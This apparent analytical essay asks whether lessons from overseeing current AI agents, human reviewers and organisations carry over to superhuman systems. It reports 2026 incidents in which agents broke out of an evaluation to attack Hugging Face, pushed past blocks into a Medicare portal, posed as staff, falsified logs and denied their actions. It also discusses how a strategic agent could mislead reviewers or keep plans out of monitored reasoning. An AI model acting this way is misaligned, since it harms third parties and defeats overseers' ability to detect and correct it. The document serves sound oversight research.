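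METR's method leaves some doubt about its findings. The investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. One copy's summary of an agent's disguised submission to Hugging Face did not state plainly that the submission was deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the copies lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR did not think the redactions affected its conclusions.

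The Decoder reports that METR has proposed asking, after any such incident, whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse under other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. It is the most important question for judging whether experience with current AI transfers to superhuman systems, because those systems would operate under different circumstances.

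### Where the other cases belong

In the Medicare breach, an OpenAI agent seems to have broken limits. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent was looking for statistics at OpenAI's request.

Anthropic's cases and the AISI runs probably belong in the same grade, though some may not reach it. In a badly configured cyber test, for example, an agent could attack a real company believing the company was part of the exercise, and so do harm without knowingly breaking a limit. The agents at Epoch's site went further, since posing as staff is an attempt to deceive people. Their persistence is less surprising because they were told never to give up, but nobody had told them to impersonate anyone.

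Grok Bot's behaviour is harder to classify. Continuing after an owner had said no four times might be resistance to correction, which would count as opposition. But the bot might equally have lost the instruction from its memory overnight. NewCore also says the bot denied what it had done, though a bot with no memory of its actions could do this without meaning to deceive anyone.

The email scripts are the best candidate for a case of opposition, because no task that OpenAI has described called for secretly copying someone's mail. OpenAI suspects, but says it is uncertain, that they were a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent will read. If that is right, the agent misapplied its defensive training and had no hidden aim. A single set of scripts that never ran is too little evidence to decide. Similar scripts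 from agents without that training would be stronger evidence of opposition.

### What the uncooperative cases are worth

Today's agents have knowingly crossed limits, coordinated with one another against instructions and falsified records, and people have had to detect and stop them. The sceptics' premise is therefore false as a general claim. Some of the lessons should apply even more strongly to more capable systems. After OpenAI closed the route its agents had used and restarted the evaluations, the agents found another within about two days. A more capable agent would presumably search at least as well. None of about 1,200 copies reported another, so supervisors of stronger agents should not count on copies to do so.

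Other lessons depend on how these particular agents behaved. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR noticed that the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. The monitor would be much less useful against an agent that had learned to keep its plans out of its chain of thought.

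The agents on record may also be the kind that are easiest to catch. Under the decision rule for a waiting system, an agent with almost nothing to lose will act even when it is likely to fail. Many agents on the message board thought their task was impossible, or that the grader would disqualify them whatever they did. One reasoned before a risky experiment: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A system with more to lose would not have acted in the same position. The agents may not have calculated this way, but their reasoning suggests that at least some were reckless because they had nothing left to lose.

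The search for past cases has a similar bias. OpenAI says that hindsight has made it better at finding behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack, so its review is likely to find more agents that resemble the ones it already knows, and the count of affected organisations will rise the more it looks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Even a complete review of those runs could find only what the logs recorded, and the agents were learning to tamper with logs.

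In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The cases of October and November count against a literal reading of this forecast, because people were still catching agents. But those agents were all clumsy or open enough for someone to notice.

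## Do the weaknesses of human supervisors persist as systems improve?

People noticed the misbehaving agents of 2026 because somebody was watching or something broke. Those who expect oversight experience to transfer argue that people watch a system less closely as it improves, and that the cause lies in the people rather than the system. If they are right, people overseeing a superhuman system would have lapses of attention like today's, and perhaps worse ones.

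### How checking turns into approval

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, but a machine that rarely fails gives them little practice at either. More may depend on the operator as the machine becomes more advanced.

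The invented software team could go through the same decline without anyone being lazy. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 changes a day. If the agent makes a mistake in one change out of ten, she has about two to find every day, so she has good reason to read closely. If it makes a mistake in one change out of 1,000, she has one to find about every ten weeks. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Reading code is more absorbing than watching a dial, so the reviewer may last longer. Making her sign for every change would not necessarily keep her attentive. Plant operators often had to keep a log for the same purpose, and Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

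The reviewer also trusts the agent more with each uneventful week. At first she reads its summary before the code, and later she reads only the summary. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make when they rely too much on a machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example if the reviewer misses a flaw because no test failed. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong directions, for example if she merges a change she had doubts about because the agent called it safe.

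A supervisor's own skill also fades. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may be inexperienced again. When the readings swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her adjustments. She usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual when she has less. She also lacks a current understanding of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but an operator who answers an alarm has to act without it.

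### Experiments on people who monitor machines

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how a machine's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Forty people did a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant in some conditions, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions when the routine's reliability was constant than when it varied.

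People's attention declined when the machine's performance stayed constant, even at a poor level, so this does not quite show that a better machine gets worse supervision. A superhuman system might be similarly constant, or it might be excellent at most tasks and erratic at a few, which could keep its overseers more alert. New models that behave differently might also keep them alert for a while.

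When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. A hospital could apply this by appointing someone only to monitor, although half-hour sessions don't show how well that person would perform over a working day. A programmer using an agent can't separate the roles as easily. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, she is both the user who wants her task finished and the overseer who must decide whether to let the agent continue.

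Researchers later pooled 18 experiments that compared lower with higher degrees of automation. A machine with a low degree only gathers or analyses information, while one with a high degree chooses or carries out actions. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how consistently performance rose or fell with the ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall (−0.29). These declines seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions, and a coding agent is well past that point. The evidence for the declines was weaker than for the benefit, and several experiments found none.

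Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in a complex system. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, and would rather derive principles from observing complex work. Their doubt applies more strongly to a superhuman system, which differs from a flight simulation in far more ways than a power station does. The experiments are better evidence that certain weaknesses exist than of how large they will be.

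Driving provides cases outside the laboratory. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the system and reported that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails and calls. In the fatal crash, Kahn and colleagues write, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. American safety regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. Because these are counts of crashes, they give little indication of how often drivers stopped paying attention without crashing. Kahn and colleagues also mention a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Similarly, an overseer who trusts an agent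 because it is excellent at programming could also trust it to judge which customer data it may share, even if it is mediocre at that.

### Approval and review of coding agents

People approve nearly everything coding agents ask to do, but that alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a particular command. Plans may need changing more often, but the difference suggests that the same people can be demanding when they have their own view of what they are approving.

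By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any command without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users probably knew they had given up a safeguard, so their behaviour is better described as a choice than a lapse.

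He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that review of finished code has also declined. They followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the company had roughly reached its target.

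| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Of every 100 pull requests before the target, people commented on about 39, and no person reviewed about 11. By April 2026 those 100 had grown to 310, of which people commented on about 65, and no person reviewed about 99. People therefore did not put less effort into review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled most of the extra load by approving without comment about twice as often as before.

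This looks more like a limit on how much people can review than a failure of vigilance, so telling them to concentrate would be less likely to fix it. A better agent would produce even more work, and supervisors would have the same few hours to read it.

The company saw no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow a change written by AI with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI review may have made up for the lost human review, or the human review may never have caught much. But developers undo only the changes they recognise as bad, so the result also fits a rise in undetected faults. He and colleagues read it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit what developers could spend on it.

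The pattern is less uniform in public code. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI repositories on GitHub from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that rate hardly changed after agents arrived. The median gap between these and pull requests with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. Among contributors who seemed to run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Agents therefore seem to have strengthened an existing habit of working without formal review by others.

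Based partly on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers thought AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but in a survey those who had adopted them found it no easier to keep up. Teams that were already struggling may have been the first to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

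### Oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a stronger claim, that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities oversight requires. Reviewers who approve actions all day gather less evidence themselves, consider fewer alternatives, and begin to rely on easily read signs, such as a fluent explanation or a passing test. Since they no longer do the task themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to recognize when those signs are misleading. Beginners may never acquire that knowledge. Experts are at risk just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a language new to her.

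The separate parts of this argument have better support than the whole. Anthropic's testers became less likely to stop a dangerous command within a single session, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting effects on studies of earlier automation, developers' own accounts, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connections between brain regions. But letting a machine do the writing might reduce some kinds of brain activity without making someone a worse writer. To establish that overseeing AI erodes people's skills, researchers would need to test how well people find faults without AI, before and after some months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the task themselves.

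Bainbridge raises a related worry that matters more for transfer. The people monitoring automatic plants at the time had once run plants by hand, and she feared that the automatic systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Most experienced reviewers of AI code today likewise learned to program without agents. Their record may overstate what their successors will catch, even if AI stops improving, because those successors may lack the same skills.

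### Which weaknesses grow with reliability

If attention declines because errors are rare, a better system will make the problem worse. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and have more trouble noticing the occasional failure. The laboratory studies suggest the same but do not settle it, because one varied how constant a machine's reliability was and the others varied how much of the task the machine did. None had people supervise AI agents of different reliability for months and compared how many errors they caught.

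Approval fatigue, another weakness, could shrink, because it comes from frequent requests and a better agent might make fewer of them. A user asked about five decisions a day instead of 200 might give each one the attention that users now give to plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something like this, treating expert attention as scarce and asking for it only where a decision needs human judgement. But somebody or something has to choose the five decisions, and if the agent does, the user will never see a dangerous action that the agent classifies as routine.

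Checking less can also be sensible. If reading a change carefully takes ten minutes and always reveals any error, a reviewer spends 100 minutes for each error she finds when the agent is wrong one time in ten. When it is wrong one time in 1,000, she spends about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Most teams would rather accept the error. This would be a mistake only if the rare error could be catastrophic, or if the agent could tell when they had stopped reading. So the same loss of vigilance that does little harm with a good and honest system may be very dangerous with a strategic one.

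Planting errors is one way to keep a reviewer alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed ones as a signal that she needs a break, a different task or more training. But as real errors become rarer, planted ones make up more of the errors she sees. If one change in 10,000 has a real error and the team plants an error in one of every 100, about 99% of the errors she encounters will be planted, so she may mainly learn to spot planted errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. A team can avoid that by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it planted.

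People may also adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, so someone has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, which seems the stronger reply. People learn to supervise complicated activities only when the activity is stable and they get feedback about their mistakes. An overseer lacks both conditions if the agent improves every few months and its errors are hardly ever visible.

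Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators. She thought operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if managers would not accept that. An AI company would have to pay for this training when its systems' good record made the training seem least necessary.

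### Handing the checking to AI monitors

If people are poor monitors, developers can use AI monitors instead, and would then have less reason to care whether human vigilance fails with better systems. Anthropic's results support using AI monitors for routine approvals. In its experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. The check also performed equally well throughout a session. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because another AI model graded the harm and users chose which mode to work in.

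A company might keep a person as a backup to the automated check. In Anthropic's data, this would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Six commands are too few to say much about why, but these results give no sign that people are good at catching what a machine misses. The same commands may be hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

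Some companies no longer let people review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes this rule from the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents. Most organisations still give people a role, and it tends to be the one Bainbridge described. Anthropic returns a session to manual approval when the check has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in total. It also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The person therefore has little to do while the agent works normally, but must decide what to do when the agent is in difficulty or the stakes are high.

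Someone also has to supervise the monitor. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working properly, since the operator would not watch it closely after a long period without trouble. A good monitor should fail less often than the agent it watches, so a person will find it even harder to stay alert for the monitor's failures. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's agents in June 2026, but the staff who received it decided they did not need to act.

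AI monitors make some lessons about human attention obsolete, especially those about how to word a permission request or how many requests a person can handle in an hour. The weaknesses remain in the smaller group of people who set the monitor's rules, read its alerts and decide whether it still works. Much more depends on each of these people's attention than on that of a programmer approving commands.

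### Remedies that depend on an honest machine

Most advice on helping overseers comes from work on machines such as cockpit displays, which may be badly designed but do not deliberately mislead anyone. Designers of AI systems often propose that an agent should explain what it did and why, so that a tired reviewer can quickly see where to look. If the agent is strategic, it could use the explanation to direct her away from the problem. Overseers of superhuman systems would then still need help, but they could not rely on the best-known form of it.

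Agents already give inaccurate accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. In other experiments, agents that could not complete a task presented unsupported results, substituted other sources for the ones they could not get, or fabricated files. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a model that learns which failures its users tend to notice. Such a model could choose its plans, explanations and timing so that users don't notice the problem. This could happen without a hidden aim if training rewards approval and reviewers approve confident summaries more readily than candid ones.

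More explanation may not help, even when it is true. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Mitchell and colleagues add that using an explanation requires critical thinking, one of the abilities they expect heavy use of AI to weaken.

Other remedies depend much less on the agent's honesty. An organisation can limit shifts, rotate reviewers and bar people from approving results that benefit them. Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer does not become their starting point. Auditors can compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, provided the agent cannot alter the log. Mitchell and colleagues note that many of these measures do not rely on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they should still help when that judgement has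 deteriorated.

Restrictions on what an agent can reach don't depend on the agent being honest or the supervisor being attentive. Claude Code, for example, can run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command does little damage. Anthropic says this is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. As the agent becomes more useful, its users will want it to do more outside the sandbox. Capable agents also sometimes find ways out of environments that people believed were closed, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

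### Persuading the supervisor

Automation bias can weaken oversight even if the system does nothing to exploit it. A persuasive system could also influence its supervisor directly, by arguing that a suspicious action is harmless or that a restriction should be lifted. This possibility complicates the claim that human weaknesses stay the same whatever the system can do, because a more capable system may be much better at persuading people even if they are no easier to persuade than before.

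Current models already outperform skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI changed opinions more effectively than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm each try to get people to donate money to charity. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The model kept its advantage when real donations were at stake, even though the researchers had told it to use only one strategy, giving information about how much good a donation would do.

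The experiments did not involve supervisors. The people who donated had little reason to be suspicious, and could be glad afterwards that they had given. An engineer deciding whether to give an agent access to a payment database has a duty to refuse if in doubt, and can often test the agent's claims. The result may also depend on the setting, since earlier work found that a model's effect on people's opinions did not predict its effect on their actions. Even so, the model's advantage in changing opinions was associated with conversations that contained a lot of information. A persuasive agent may sound like a well-prepared colleague, so watching for flattery or emotional pressure is not enough to protect an overseer. Some agents have already tried cruder methods, such as posing as staff on Epoch AI's website.

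People may not notice that their judgement is getting worse, either. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. If a company measured oversight by asking its overseers whether they felt well informed, the people the agent had misled most could give the highest ratings.

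Organisations can partly protect the person who decides by controlling how the agent communicates with them. They can make approval depend on test results or on rules set in advance, and let a second reviewer decide without reading the agent's argument. These measures have a drawback that grows as systems become more capable. A superhuman system might have an excellent reason for an unusual action, and an overseer who refuses to hear arguments will reject the good ones along with the bad.

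### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people who carry it out must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard them. Nobody has to comply yet, because a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

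The duty to stay alert to automation bias recognises the problem, but a person can know about it and still lose concentration after half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Passi and Singh point out that the power to intervene is similarly limited, because being able to pause an agent is of little use to someone who cannot see what it has been doing or judge when to stop it. They fear that users will become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

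Tesla's experience suggests that warnings may achieve little. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars and sent them a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the automatic steering if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues report that the update came with written notes that drivers could skip, and that American regulators opened a new investigation into it four months later. Companies preparing for Article 14 could instead test their overseers with planted errors, at both the start and end of a shift, and change the job if people stop finding them.

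## Do lessons about organisations hold whatever the system can do?

How much a person supervising an AI system can achieve depends on the organisation she works for. Her managers set her workload, decide whether anyone tests her, and choose what to do when she reports a problem. Barkett and colleagues argue that the pressures on such managers have little to do with the technology they manage. They find the same pressures at NASA, at a nuclear power station and at Boeing, and expect those pressures to push AI companies towards failure however capable AI becomes.

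### How organisations drift towards an accident

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. She concluded that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, because their organisation had given them reasons to think so for years. She rejected the common explanation that managers weigh safety against the benefits of ignoring it and knowingly take the risk. If she is right, better managers might well have made the same decision, and an extra rule might not have helped, since the managers were following the rules they had.

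One of the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues take from this research is production pressure, the demand to deliver on time, which makes safety checks look like obstacles. NASA had already delayed *Challenger*'s launch several times. Engineers were supposed to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but by the evening before the launch, anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe, which engineers can rarely do in advance.

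False assurance from prior success explains how NASA came to accept the eroded seals. NASA took each safe return as a sign that the design could tolerate the damage. This differs from trusting a clean record too much, because NASA's record contained plenty of warnings, which managers had come to count as successes.

Structural secrecy keeps information about a danger from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding it, and division of labour and ordinary reporting lines are enough to cause it. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the core partly melted. For years, staff had improvised fixes for small anomalies without reporting them, because they could not treat each one as a crisis. Engineers had also repeatedly modified the plant. When the valve stuck, the operators saw contradictory readings and acted on a mistaken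 idea of what was happening inside the reactor.

Independent oversight erodes when a regulator and the industry it regulates come to work as partners. To compete quickly with a new Airbus, Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which also spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The modified aircraft, the 737 MAX, had software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more power to do this and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who objected. Faulty sensor data then triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

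According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies have all four problems at once. Staff who want to delay a release must persuade those who want to hurry, and a model that causes no visible harm makes the next one easier to approve. Safety researchers may document a problem without having the authority to change the outcome. Much as Boeing did, the companies also define, run and enforce most of the tests meant to constrain them. Outsiders struggle to check the results because the necessary expertise comes from building the models.

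These mechanisms don't depend on the system being weak. Greater capability could make some of them stronger, so "regardless of how capable" may understate the problem. A company with a superhuman system would have even more to gain by releasing it first, and outside inspectors would probably fall further behind its staff.

### What old accidents can establish

The three accidents show how organisations drift but not how often drift ends in disaster, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose accidents that investigators documented exhaustively, and launches that go well don't get comparable inquiries. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, from rail to healthcare. But the review set out to collect studies that applied the idea of normalization of deviance, so it was likely to find it. To estimate the danger for an AI company,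 we would also need to know how many organisations worked under similar pressure without a disaster.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analogy. The full evidence for drift exists only after the failure it predicts. Engineers can inspect a seal and measure its erosion, but most of the properties that make an AI system dangerous are much harder to measure, and staff may be unable to tell an alarming anomaly from ordinary behaviour. AI companies are also far more aware of the dangers of their work than NASA or Boeing were, and employ many people to study them. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also treat companies and governments as examples of one phenomenon, although a state programme and a commercial laboratory have different incentives.

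They do propose a way to distinguish drift from learning. Researchers could collect every revision of a company's safety policy and see what came before each one. A company that is learning should change its rules in response to new safety information, usually by clarifying or tightening them, while a drifting company should loosen them when competition increases. The test would need to cover a long period, because organisations often tighten their rules after an accident. NASA did so after *Challenger*, but lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after managers dismissed damage to its heat shield as a maintenance problem.

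A more important difference for superhuman systems is that, in the historical cases, somebody usually had the crucial information. Engineers at Morton Thiokol knew about the seals, and engineers at the FAA had raised concerns about how it was certifying the aircraft. Even at Three Mile Island, where no operator understood the whole situation, much of the relevant information existed somewhere in the organisation. Reformers could therefore promise that an organisation would be safer if it listened to its own experts. A company with a superhuman system might have no expert who understood it well enough to be worried. The diagnosis that managers tend to ignore warnings would still hold, but protecting the people who give warnings would help only if someone knew enough to give one.

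Several of the recommendations by Barkett and colleagues depend on such people. For example, they want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to set up anonymous reporting without blame, as aviation has. They also recommend that each new generation of models should need its own evidence of safety before release, whatever happened with the previous generation. This rule depends less on such people, because it could stop a release even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. But developers would still have to work out how to produce convincing evidence about a system they did not understand. Barkett and colleagues thus argue that lessons about organisations transfer, while advising organisations not to rely on one model's good record when judging the next.

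### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. The parts of such a system interact in ways nobody planned and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

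The attack on Hugging Face resembles the accidents Perrow described. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that engineers wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding the software service after its outage, before the people in charge understood what the board meant. The evaluation had seemed separate from OpenAI's other systems, and from Hugging Face, until the agents connected them.

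Partly in reaction to Perrow, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied organisations that ran hazardous technology and still managed to avoid accidents. They looked at nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied their findings to AI. Researchers summarise them as five habits:

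- preoccupation with failure: staff study every near miss, and treat an absence of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough;
- reluctance to simplify: people with different training interpret the same event and regularly challenge one another's conclusions;
- sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows what the system is doing, and checks whether known inputs explain its behaviour;
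- commitment to resilience: teams practise handling surprises, including by improvising;
- loose structure: anyone can halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads widely so that it reaches whoever can understand it.

The US Navy set a precedent for adopting these habits around an automated system. Its cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Dietterich cites a report that the Navy afterwards introduced high-reliability practices on ships with the same Aegis defence system, which can operate autonomously.

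Perrow and the high-reliability researchers can both be right, because better practice can make an accident much rarer even if it is bound to happen eventually. If a plant has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 40%. Reducing the yearly chance to 0.1% lowers that to about 5%. This is a great improvement if the catastrophe would destroy one plant, but the remaining 5% matters much more if the catastrophe would be irrecoverable for everyone. Ten equally careful organisations with independent risks would also bring the chance of at least one catastrophe back up to about 40%. An excellent organisation might then gain time for its members to look for a safer design.

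Dietterich thinks some technology should stay out of the hands of organisations that cannot run it reliably. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police. At 15 public events, the system found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. A police force could have staff check every alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who might be armed would have no time to check. The same principle could apply to a superhuman system, in which case nobody should deploy it until some organisation could run it reliably. But at AI companies, the developer usually decides whether its own organisation is reliable enough.

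Another of Dietterich's proposals looks less likely to transfer. He wants AI systems to watch their human colleagues for problems such as complacency and overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations. This could save a tired team from a serious mistake if the system is dependable, but a strategic system could use the same power to stop people from investigating it.

### AI as normal technology

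Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for expecting organisational experience to last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could stand far above people. Humans have always extended their abilities with tools, so they compare AI systems with people who have AI to help them. They expect there to be few real tasks in which machines far outperform such people, as they do in chess.

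Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, and want organisations to prevent that growth from giving AI systems dangerous amounts of power. They recommend familiar engineering methods, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when a measurement passes a limit, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They have a low opinion of requiring a person to approve every decision. They expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

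If they are right, most organisational lessons should transfer, since people with AI tools will remain a match for the systems they control. But they describe what they consider the median outcome, and they say they do not know what comes after it. They do not claim that organisations could control a system that outperformed people with AI assistants, and they think planning for one now is neither necessary nor useful. Their comparison also assumes that the assistants are on the people's side, which is in question if the assistants are strategic.

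One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions is that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. The experiment in which a model raised more money than professional canvassers does not refute this, because people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had already made about earlier tests. But the result does make the prediction seem less likely to hold than if the canvassers had raised more.

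"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will encourage good control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. It gives self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a small sample from an industry where crashes happen on public roads and regulators can ban unsafe vehicles.

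The events of 2026 suggest that the market's influence on safety doesn't extend to internal testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly when companies deploy AI, and much less while they develop it. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledges that such evaluations lacked some of the safeguards it used in its products. When it later tested models with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT behave well for customers, but that reason didn't apply to an evaluation no customer was using.

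### What the companies blamed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their incidents in late August. The table lists the main organisational causes that OpenAI and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named, and the changes each company made in response.

| Company | What went wrong | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leaders of the response in early July did not understand what another team had seen in May | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond, and who may stop or restart a run |
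| OpenAI | Monitors that read the chain of thought did not cover the evaluation | Made them compulsory when its stronger models use tools in training or evaluations |
| OpenAI | Agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible | More training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Anthropic | An outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake | Asked partners to verify isolation before every evaluation |
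| Anthropic | Evaluations relied largely on one layer of defence, with reviews mostly afterwards and only of samples | An automated check that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person |

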